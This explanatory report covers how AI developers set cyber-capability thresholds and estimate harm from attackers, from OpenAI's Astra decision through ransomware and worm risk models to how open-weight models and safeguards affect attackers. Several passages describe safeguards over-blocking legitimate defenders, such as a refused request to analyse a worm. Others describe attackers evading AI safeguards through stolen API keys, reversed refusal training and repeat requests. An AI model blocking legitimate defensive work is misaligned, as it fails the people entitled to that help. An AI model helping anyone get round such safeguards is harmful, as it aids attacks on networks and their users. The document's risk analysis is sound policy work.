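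In practice attempts aren't independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 209 of 1,270 runs (about 16%) on 50 challenges, with an average of roughly 25 runs per challenge. If every run had had the same 16% chance of success, the model would probably have solved about 49 challenges at least once, but it solved 12. Extra attempts help an attacker with tasks the model can sometimes do, so a company should report results for each task and for several numbers of attempts.

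Human help can also change whether a model crosses a threshold. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the AI agent failed to reach the internal network on its own, but most of the professionals who directed it got in. On that evidence, the agent would fall short of a threshold for fully automated attacks on such a network, but could easily cross one for meaningful uplift to a professional.

### OpenAI's decision about Astra

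OpenAI made the most prominent cyber threshold decision of 2026 without naming an attacker. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). The GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026), the safety document published with the model, describes Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level.

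The decision depended on how little human help the model needed. A model meets the Critical threshold, regardless of who is using it, if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems "without human intervention" or carry out a novel attack from a broad goal.

Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits.

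The published benchmark results reflect the access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders, not the model's default settings, so they describe an attacker who has obtained that access or got round the normal safeguards. OpenAI also says Astra worked without "a person guiding each step", which is a weaker claim than "without human intervention". An expert may still contribute a lot by preparing the system and recognising a promising result. In AISI's later tests, Astra broke into a hardened network without human help, which makes it more plausible that the model needs little expertise from its user.

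The published examples cover a browser and an operating system, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether success on a few hard targets would carry over to others. A cautious judgement was reasonable given the stakes, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-off test as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

A threshold based on expert users might have produced a decision sooner, because a model can help a professional long before it can work alone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, similarly criticises the High threshold on the grounds that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. OpenAI's wording could cover that case, since it lists automation as one way of removing bottlenecks and doesn't exclude others, but automation is the only way it describes.

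Decisions about weapons of mass destruction have depended more openly on who the attacker is. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop such weapons.

### What the law requires

New laws require developers to publish more about their thresholds and tests, but leave them largely free to choose how they describe attackers. According to Zhang, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make safety policies compulsory for frontier developers. Both laws and the EU's AI Act are also starting to require developers to provide information about how they evaluate their models. Zhang concludes that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency and not prescribed specific technical measures. Zhang doesn't mention a requirement in any of the three laws that a company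 name the attacker in its threshold.

Jackson and colleagues describe a stricter duty under SB 53, which they say requires developers to set measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk that automatically trigger safeguards and disclosure. OpenAI evidently reads the law less strictly. It designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, yet it uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

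Under the EU code, OpenAI publishes a summary of how it assesses and reduces what the code calls systemic risks. The cyberattack risks include lowering barriers for malicious actors and increasing the impact of their operations. That description covers both novices and experts but doesn't help testers choose between them.

OpenAI's legal framework also counts a risk as severe if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This threshold fits the profile of one attacker who causes a catastrophe. A company that built its tests around the figure could easily overlook harm that adds up over many small attacks, although the definition doesn't exclude such harm.

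### Should a threshold name an attacker?

A threshold is easier to check when it names an attacker, because outsiders can compare that attacker with the participants in a trial. They can object if a company promised to plan for a professional gang but tested amateurs. Magic's undergraduate allows this comparison, and Amazon's moderately skilled attacker allows a less precise one.

Naming a low-skilled attacker can make a threshold cautious or lax, depending on how the threshold is worded. Some thresholds concern an attacker's overall chance of success, as Magic's does for the student. A model will usually cross such a threshold for a strong attacker before a weak one, so a company that names a weak attacker can release a model that already makes professionals very dangerous. Other thresholds, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, concern uplift. A model may cross these for a novice first, because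 an expert has less to gain.

Descriptions of specific attackers can also become outdated quickly. Breaking into AISI's hardened range costs an estimated $50 a run, so the $1 million budget of Magic's example student would now pay for 20,000 runs. Few people planning for attacks today would use a student with that budget as their example of an amateur.

A threshold that doesn't specify an attacker can still become outdated. The same commentary on OpenAI's 2025 revision called the Critical threshold "extremely high", but Astra reached it less than 17 months after OpenAI published the revision.

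The more serious objection is that real attackers may not resemble the named ones. A policy written only for "low-skilled" individuals and "well-resourced" states could miss both the students in Changsha and the lone activist with stolen API keys. A capability threshold that applies regardless of who the user is would be less likely to miss them.

Companies can keep such a threshold and still specify the attackers their tests assume. They could publish results for several attacker profiles and revise those profiles, but not the threshold, as attackers change. Each profile would need enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Amazon's example of an undergraduate's understanding of hacking describes the attacker's knowledge but leaves out time, money and the number of attempts.

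## How is a profile turned into an estimate of harm?

Some companies and laws state their thresholds in dollars. OpenAI's legal framework, for example, treats $1 billion of damage in a single incident as severe. A threat profile contains no such figure, so a developer has to work out what the attackers it describes would cost. The basic formula is a multiplication:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

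Most parts of a profile affect one of these factors. Motive helps determine how many people try, while their time, money and fear of arrest limit how often they try. Skill and access affect their chance of success. The damage depends on the target and on much that the attacker neither wants nor controls, as with WannaCry. The three effects of AI that NIST describes match the first three factors. Accessibility adds actors, automation adds attempts, and attainment raises the chance of success.

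To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success. Together they make 1,000 attempts, succeed 20 times and do $20 million of harm a year. If a new model raises the number of gangs to 150, the attempts per gang to 12 and the success rate to 3%, while the damage per success stays the same, they make 1,800 attempts, succeed 54 times and do $54 million of harm. The harm rises 2.7-fold (1.5 × 1.2 × 1.5), although no single factor rises by more than half.

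A developer may want to know how much of that rise comes from each factor. Changing one factor at a time gives answers that depend on the order of the changes. The 50 extra gangs add $10 million if they are counted before the other changes and $18 million if counted after. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn a product into a sum. The natural logarithms of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.5 are about 0.405, 0.182 and 0.405, which add up to about 0.993, the logarithm of 2.7. On this scale, about 41% of the rise comes from more actors, 18% from more attempts and 41% from greater success.

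Expected harm is an average over many possible years, so a 1% chance of a $10 billion catastrophe counts the same as a certain loss of $100 million, although a government would prepare for them very differently.

### A baseline for one kind of ransomware

Real figures are hard to find, mainly because attackers hide their failures. In one baseline, Murray and colleagues estimated the harm from gangs of about ten people (OC3) that steal and lock the data of companies with 75 to 250 employees. They filled the gaps by assuming that ten such gangs each make 200 attempts a year, succeed 6.4% of the time and cause about $0.8 million of damage per success, for a total of $102 million a year.

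The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at the nine stages of the attack that can fail. Each chance is at least 50%, such as 60% for getting in and 65% for moving laterally. Because the chances multiply, AI that made each of these stages a tenth more likely to succeed would more than double the overall chance (1.1⁹ is about 2.4). But perfect help with one stage that already works 90% of the time would raise the overall chance by only 11%.

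Ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage. Murray and colleagues assumed that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. They put recovery costs at $650,000. Total harm depends on the mean payment, so Verizon's median would be the wrong figure to use. A few enormous payments can pull the mean far above the median.

They also checked whether the result was believable. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, which might leave each member with $150,000 after costs. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they thought did such work earned that much, ransoms would total about $600 million. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million for 2024. This check would catch a gross error, but it can't confirm each factor separately. Twenty gangs making 100 attempts each would give the same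 total, and AI might affect those gangs differently.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

The ransomware baseline comes from a set of nine models that SaferAI published in 2025. Each model combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. Murray and colleagues chose common, realistic scenarios, left out near-duplicates, and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

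| Attacker | Scenario | Expected harm with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to divert payments from smaller firms | Largest rise |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion with purchased passwords | Rise |
| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Rise |
| OC3 | Knocking financial companies' services offline | Rise |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small companies | Rise |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large companies | Fall |
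| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Rise |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Rise |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Fall |

For each scenario, they first estimated a baseline in which AI was too weak to help. They then used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to link a model's test scores to the factors in the formula. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, which can be ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts assumed that a model could solve a given task and all the easier ones, then estimated factors such as how many gangs would be active or how often they would get in.

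The experts had to assume a lot to make this connection. For example, neither benchmark tests negotiation, but Murray and colleagues tied a gang's success at extracting a ransom to Cybench, partly because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well the gang could encrypt the data. They acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for this.

Placing a real model on the scale was also awkward. They ranked 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty, with help from a language model. The best model they knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and these ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

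Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited to take part agreed. They considered only ransomware attacks on small companies, because even that scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons online and revised their estimates in a second round.

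For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers. They also used these simulated experts for the ransomware scenario, to compare them with the human experts.

The last step was Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Thousands of runs produce a distribution of possible harm, from which analysts can read the average and the spread. Each run uses only one expert so that it doesn't combine, for example, one person's high estimate of the number of gangs with another's low estimate of their success.

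### What the simulated experts expected

The simulated experts estimated that AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so the same proportion may not hold for all cyberattacks.

The estimated harm rose most for phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts cited AI's ability to write personalised messages and collect information about victims. But the FBI's flat phishing figures for 2023 suggest that good writing doesn't guarantee more fraud, so this result needs more support from real cases. For other attacks, the rise in estimated harm followed no steady pattern from OC1 to OC5.

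No single factor explained most of the increases either. Using the logarithmic method from the example above, Murray and colleagues found that attempts per actor were never the main driver. The simulated experts predicted that attackers who struck more often would be more likely to get caught and would run short of infrastructure. In the cases Anthropic has published since then, however, the clearest change was in how many victims one person could attack. Those cases were unusual, but they make it risky to assume that attempts per actor will stay fairly steady.

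The researchers also paired small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers move up to better-defended victims. For ransomware, they found no clear sign of this, because the number of gangs attacking large companies hardly rose. For electricity companies, the number of attackers rose more for the large target than for the small one, especially at the highest level of AI capability, but the number of successful attacks rose less.

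### Why two of the risks fell

Expected harm fell when attackers had access to AI in the scenarios for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, and in the espionage scenario all four factors went down. This is odd, because attackers could simply not use the AI. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would slow skilled attackers down and sometimes mislead them. The experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average.

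Narrowing a range can lower the estimated harm even when the most likely value stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. An invented baseline with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 15 has a mean of (1 + 8 + 15) ÷ 6 = 4. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 2 but narrows the range to between 1 and 3, the mean drops to (1 + 8 + 3) ÷ 6 = 2, which halves the estimated harm.

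So some of the fall is probably an artefact. The explanation that AI gets in the way has some support, because GTG-1002's operators had to check claims that Claude had made up. But the group still found the model useful enough to run much of its campaign, and the Russian spies in Anthropic's 2026 report used AI at every stage. A developer shouldn't take the espionage result as evidence that states gain nothing.

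### Human and simulated experts

In the only scenario that both groups assessed, ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the gaps compound. If estimates of actors, attempts and damage are each 70% lower, the product is about 37 times lower. In the study, the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

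Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. The humans weren't always consistent. One gave a value a third of the baseline, as if AI would hinder the gangs, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model, which makes little sense when that model can do everything the weaker one can. They also disagreed less than the humans did, perhaps because one language model simulated all five.

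The humans' reasons are at least as informative as their numbers. Some thought that technical skill wasn't the main barrier to joining the ransomware business, because newcomers need an established gang to accept them, and LockBit once asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could work alone with old, freely available ransomware, though victims may be less afraid of an unknown gang. An evaluator who accepts the first argument should expect AI to add few gangs, however capable it becomes.

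If the humans were right about quantities, the figures for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. But Murray and colleagues also made assumptions that raise the figures, namely that attackers had full access to the model's abilities, with no working safeguards, and that defenders didn't improve their security in response. These errors may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

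AI has also advanced since the study, which defined the "state of the art" as scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The BountyBench figure was already out of date because nobody had added newer models to the leaderboard, and the exploits that OpenAI's Astra produced in 2026 are well beyond what those scores represent. The study's other setting, in which a model solves every task in both benchmarks, is now the better guide, and Murray and colleagues found considerably more harm there. For sabotage of a major electricity company, the simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve every task probably could. However, the study's scale ends at the hardest benchmark task, so it can't be used to estimate how much further the risk rises once models have passed that point.

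### The survey about worms

In their study of worms, Halstead and Righetti examined a single scenario in more depth. They argue that simple models often predict as well as complex ones when data are scarce, and that a model with many parts gives its designers more chances to influence the result without anyone noticing. Their model has only three parameters for each of five attacker classes, and these classes correspond to the OC levels.

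The researchers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They invited 33 people, paid them about $700 each on average and gave them a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' own probabilities. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts replied. In December 2025 and January 2026, after Anthropic had reported the GTG-1002 campaign, 13 superforecasters and only four experts replied. The researchers chose people who were easy to reach, so the median answers don't represent the whole profession.

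Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which it helped people write "elite exploits", which spread without anyone clicking on anything, give the attacker at least an administrator's powers, and work on over ten million systems. In the second world, a hypothetical study finds that AI lets 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers (OC2) develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, the model is assumed to be available for anyone to download and to have no safeguards.

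Halstead and Righetti use the survey to estimate that there are 10,000 to 100,000 hackers in this class, so a quarter of them would be 2,500 to 25,000. If one in 10,000 of those wanted to release a destructive worm, the expected number of attackers would be 0.25 to 2.5. This tenfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about how many such hackers exist.

For each class, the model multiplies the chance that its members are capable of launching a worm by the chance that at least one would be willing to. The result, p, is that class's chance of attacking in a given year. The chance that at least one class attacks is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅). Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected harm. Adding the five chances instead would double-count years in which two classes attacked.

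Suppose, using invented numbers, that the five chances are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and that a worm would do $10 billion of damage. The chance of an attack is about 14.2%, and the expected harm is $1.42 billion a year. If AI raises the chances for the two weakest classes to 10% each, the chance of an attack rises to 28.3% and the expected harm to $2.83 billion a year. The marginal harm is the difference, about $1.4 billion a year.

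This calculation covers only the first major worm, because that attack might inspire imitators or frighten companies into improving their security. It also has no separate term for the number of attackers, so the estimate of willingness has to account for it. Halstead and Righetti now think a separate term might have been better. They supplied the damage figures themselves, since these depend more on economics than on hacking.

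Halstead and Righetti put their own and the respondents' estimates into the model, which implied that AI would raise expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide uncertainty. They also asked respondents to estimate the overall risk directly, in case the model left out something important. In the AI scenario, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

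These direct estimates are high compared with past losses. If a rise of at most fivefold led to at least $10 billion a year, respondents must have expected at least $2 billion a year without any further progress in AI. The major worms since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $11 billion in total, or about $0.7 billion a year. The respondents might have been right to allow for a catastrophe worse than any so far, since the researchers think more destructive versions of the 2017 worms could have cost around $100 billion. But a briefing entirely about that danger might also have influenced their answers.

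### Agreement on the total, disagreement on the causes

The researchers, the median expert and the median superforecaster agreed on the order of magnitude of the risk. They also broadly agreed that an elite exploit is much harder to produce than the rest of a worm, often by a factor of ten or more. Experts and superforecasters disagreed about states' willingness and mid-level attackers' abilities, both within each group and between the two.

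Experts who agree on the chance of an attack can still disagree about how much AI would change it. One expert might think a class of attackers is 80% likely to be capable of launching a worm but only 5% likely to be willing, while another thinks it is 10% likely to be capable and 40% likely to be willing. Both put the chance of an attack at 4%. If AI made that class fully capable, the first expert's estimate would rise to 5% and the second's to 40%. A developer who saw only the original 4% could not tell that the two experts ought to give opposite advice about releasing the model.

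### Comparing release policies

The survey also asked how much two policies would reduce the risk compared with releasing the weights without safeguards. Under one, the developer provides access only through its own service, with safeguards such as refusals. Under the other, trusted defenders get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else can download it.

The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would help, but respondents differed widely on how much. They expected safeguards to mainly hinder less skilled attackers, because skilled ones could probably get round them. Several doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders to fix their systems, and some thought the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit. Halstead and Righetti concluded there was no consensus on the best policy.

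People disagree about this partly because they disagree about attackers. Someone who thinks the main danger comes from thousands of moderately skilled hackers has good reason to favour safeguards, while someone more worried about states will expect safeguards to help less.

The survey's forecasts already look too late. The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed its Mythos model, whose exploits were far better than those of earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative. When they published, they didn't think AI had reached the scenario's level, because nobody had released such a model without strong safeguards, but they couldn't rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would reach it. Astra's results since then make 2031 look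 even less likely. The respondents may have underestimated the speed of AI progress without misjudging attackers' willingness, which depends on quite different evidence.

### Berkeley's network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley suggest using Bayesian networks to set thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain variables in which arrows show which variables influence which others. The probabilities of each variable's possible states depend on the variables that point to it. When new evidence arrives about one variable, software updates the probabilities of the rest. Murray and colleagues arranged their factors in such a network before sampling from it, so the two methods can be combined.

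The Berkeley example is about phishing. Its variables include the attacker's profile, how well the AI writes, how credible the message is, how well technical filters catch it and how fast defenders adapt. The final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The network is an illustration, and Jackson and colleagues don't use it to estimate overall risk.

A smaller network with invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose 80% of AI-written messages and 30% of ordinary ones are convincing. Filters stop half of all messages, and employees open 40% of the convincing messages that reach them and 10% of the unconvincing ones. An AI-written message then has a 17% chance of getting through and being opened, compared with 9.5% for an ordinary one. If defenders improve their filters to stop three-quarters of all messages, the chance for an AI-written message falls to 8.5%, which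 more than offsets the effect of the better writing.

Analysts can use the same network to reason backwards from effects to causes. If half of all phishing messages are AI-written and an employee opens one under the original filters, the chance that AI wrote it is 17 ÷ (17 + 9.5), or about 64%. Investigators could use such calculations to find the most likely causes of a rise in successful attacks.

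Jackson and colleagues list evidence that could fill in a full network, including tests of models, threat intelligence and studies of employees. In one experiment they cite, 54% of people clicked on links in automated, AI-written phishing messages. The rate was about the same for messages written by human experts, but 12% for ordinary phishing. The researchers who ran the experiment also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. An analyst who used only one of these results would badly misjudge the balance between attack and defence.

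To estimate harm in dollars, the network would need to cover not only whether somebody opens an email but also how many messages attackers send, what they do after somebody opens one and how much the victim loses. It could also leave out an important cause. A network without a variable for hosting, for example, might have failed to explain why phishing fell in 2023.

Jackson and colleagues recommend several checks for such omissions. Experts can judge whether the variables cover the whole problem, and analysts can compare the results with those of other tests. The most demanding check is to give the network only the information available before an event, such as the GTG-1002 campaign, and see whether it predicts the event. Until a network has passed tests like these, its probabilities mainly reflect its designers' beliefs.

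### Are the numbers too precise?

A figure such as $102 million looks more certain than a phrase like "substantial harm", even when it comes from multiplying guesses. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this problem and cite research suggesting that numerical estimates can convey too much confidence. In the ransomware scenario, with the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' 90% range for total yearly harm ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of roughly 200. Even this range may be too narrow, because the simulated experts tended to be too similar to one another.

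Monte Carlo sampling shows what follows from the experts' ranges, but running the calculation 100,000 times adds no new information about attackers. If all the experts share a mistake, the resulting distribution will contain it. Murray and colleagues add that reviewers who receive a finished baseline may be reluctant to move far from it.

Both research teams reply that the alternative to numbers is usually an intuition, which can be just as biased and is harder to challenge. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may have figures in mind that differ a hundredfold. Once they write down the four factors, they can see whether they disagree about the number of gangs, the success rate or the damage. In the surveys, part of the disagreement about ransomware stemmed from different views on whether newcomers need an established gang's acceptance, and much of the disagreement about worms stemmed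 from different views of states' willingness. Researchers can look for evidence on these specific questions.

This reply justifies publishing the factors, their ranges and the reasons behind them, but it doesn't justify publishing one overall total, which hides the disagreements and is the part people are most likely to repeat. A developer that reported only "$5 billion a year" would be giving a falsely precise figure without showing the reasoning behind it.

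### Can such estimates set a threshold yet?

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and their 90% range for ransomware supports that advice. A threshold of $500 million a year, for example, would fall well inside that range, so two analysts could reasonably disagree about whether a model had crossed it. The nine scenarios also can't be added up to give a model's total risk, because the researchers defined them narrowly and left out many kinds of attack.

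Thresholds often refer to the damage from one incident, as in California's SB 53 and OpenAI's legal framework, whereas the formula gives an average over a year. Expected harm of $2 billion could mean a 20% chance of a $10 billion worm or 2,000 certain attacks that cost $1 million each, and only the worm would count as a billion-dollar incident. For such thresholds, a developer needs the probability that a single attack will exceed a given size. The worm survey included a direct question about this probability, but SaferAI's main results don't provide it.

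Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle how much harm is acceptable. Halstead and Righetti point out that SB 53 uses a figure of $1 billion, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harm of more than $100 billion. Jackson and colleagues argue that society, rather than statisticians, should decide, partly because the people exposed to the risk don't control the companies that create it and may find it hard to change what those companies do.

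Rough estimates can still help with decisions that don't depend on the exact figure. Halstead and Righetti think their results are enough to justify testing models for elite exploits and considering safeguards if a model can produce them. That seems right, because a test costs very little compared with even the low end of their $1 billion to $10 billion range. A developer could also act when the harm exceeds its limit under every plausible set of assumptions, and investigate further when the answer depends on one disputed factor. For worms, that factor might be how many moderately skilled hackers would want to release one, which no benchmark measures.

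## Which attackers do access limits and safeguards stop?

A developer can use access limits and safeguards to make its own model harder for hackers to use, though it can't change how many of them want to release a worm. How much these measures help depends on where each attacker would otherwise get a capable model.

### How attackers get a capable model

There are five main routes, and they leave the developer with very different amounts of control.

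| Route | Who has used it | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The extortionist of 2025, GTG-1002, the group in Changsha | Block requests, monitor use, ban the account |
| Stolen or resold access | The French-speaking activist, some ShinyHunters affiliates | Block requests and cancel the key, though the account belongs to someone else |
| Open-weight model | Probably a China-linked espionage group | Nothing after release |
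| Stolen weights | Nobody in the cases described earlier | Nothing after the theft |
| A state's own model | Few public details | Nothing |

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attacks had become cheaper largely because hacking software is widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these hacking programs. The NCSC also says such programs are easy to detect, so its reporting may miss attackers whose tools are harder to detect.

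Far fewer attackers could build their own model. In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected only "highly capable state actors" to have the resources to build offensive models, while most other attackers would use off-the-shelf ones (ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*). A few companies may also be able to build one. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that a Chinese company, 360 Digital Security Group, has reported significant progress with its own system for discovering software flaws, though a company can build such a system around somebody else's model.

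### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on its simulated networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

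At the time, AISI didn't know whether open-weight developers could reproduce the large jump that closed models had made in April. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has since largely done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that Moonshot's model performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most tightly restricted models. Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November.

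*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, these results show rough equality rather than a lead for Kimi. Neither model broke into Zero Energy, so OpenAI's Astra models remain clearly ahead of both.

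Other estimates range more widely. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index of hacking tests compiled by the research group Epoch AI, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind on 3 December, but that figure is for general capability. A developer that used it to plan for cyberattacks would probably expect open-weight models to catch up sooner than they will.

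Open-weight models may lag further behind on hacking because it involves long operations. NIST reported in July that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that closed models do better more because they stay reliable and recover from setbacks over a long task than because they know more about security. An expert could make up for some of this weakness in open-weight models, so the gap may matter less to a skilled attacker than to a novice who needs the model to do everything.

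Safeguards barely affected these tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking tasks in a SaferAI evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI says that people who have a model's weights can often easily reverse its training to refuse.

Price isn't much of an obstacle either. Each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. In the July tests, a full-length run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models on that test, so attackers can't assume they would get the same result for less money.

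Because of these releases, removing the safeguards from a closed model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro would now add little risk, at least from attackers who can run an open-weight model. Safeguards on the Astra models still restrict capabilities that attackers can't get from open-weight models. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November, so if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one would match it between about March and June 2027.

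### Which safeguards suit which attackers?

The Frontier Model Forum suggests using threat models to choose safeguards, such as refusing particular requests about software flaws or monitoring certain outputs more closely. The table applies that idea to the attackers described so far. Few public studies measure how well safeguards work against real attackers, so most entries are judgements.

| Safeguard | Hinders most | Hinders least |
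|---|---|---|
| Refusals and real-time blocking | Novices who need the model to guide them | Experts who can do much of the work themselves |
| Monitoring and bans | Attackers who run long campaigns from one account | Users of stolen keys, who lose little when a company cancels one |
| Identity checks and verified access | Anonymous criminals and casual users | Insiders at approved organisations, and states that can create false identities |
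| Staged release | Attackers who rely on flaws that defenders can fix in time | Attackers whose victims install updates late |
| Protection of weights | Criminal groups and less capable states | The top-priority operations of leading states |
| Sharing intelligence | Groups that use several companies' models | Attackers whom nobody has noticed |

These measures do little against someone who runs another developer's open-weight model on their own computer. Sharing intelligence may still help victims learn what such attacks look like.

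### Refusals and real-time blocking

Anthropic divides the hacking requests it blocks into two categories, as its customer Cycode explains. "Prohibited use", such as writing ransomware or stealing data on a large scale, has little or no legitimate purpose, and Anthropic blocks it for everyone. "High-risk dual-use" work, such as exploiting software flaws, can also help defenders, and Anthropic unblocks it for those it has verified.

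Blocking probably stops novices most often, as it did in Tang and colleagues' hacking contest. An expert can often do the refused step alone, while a beginner may have no other way forward. But many participants in RAND's trial asked again after a refusal, so a single refusal isn't a strong barrier even for beginners.

Safeguards also block defenders. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude to help analyse a worm that targeted Claude Code and was stealing login tokens, but Claude's safeguards blocked the request. Requests like this are hard to classify because a defender who wants to stop the worm and a criminal who wants to copy it would ask many of the same questions.

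Even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than malicious ones if malicious requests are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 security requests is malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 95 malicious ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of the blocked requests would be harmless. If the developer loosened the filter until it blocked only 0.1% of harmless requests, it would still block about 100 of them and would probably miss more attackers.

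Anthropic tries to reduce this problem in its Fable models by giving users a weaker answer instead of none. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it sent requests on some topics to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company set the safeguards conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but they took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average. That percentage covers all Fable users, most of whom presumably never ask about hacking, so the share among security workers could be far higher.

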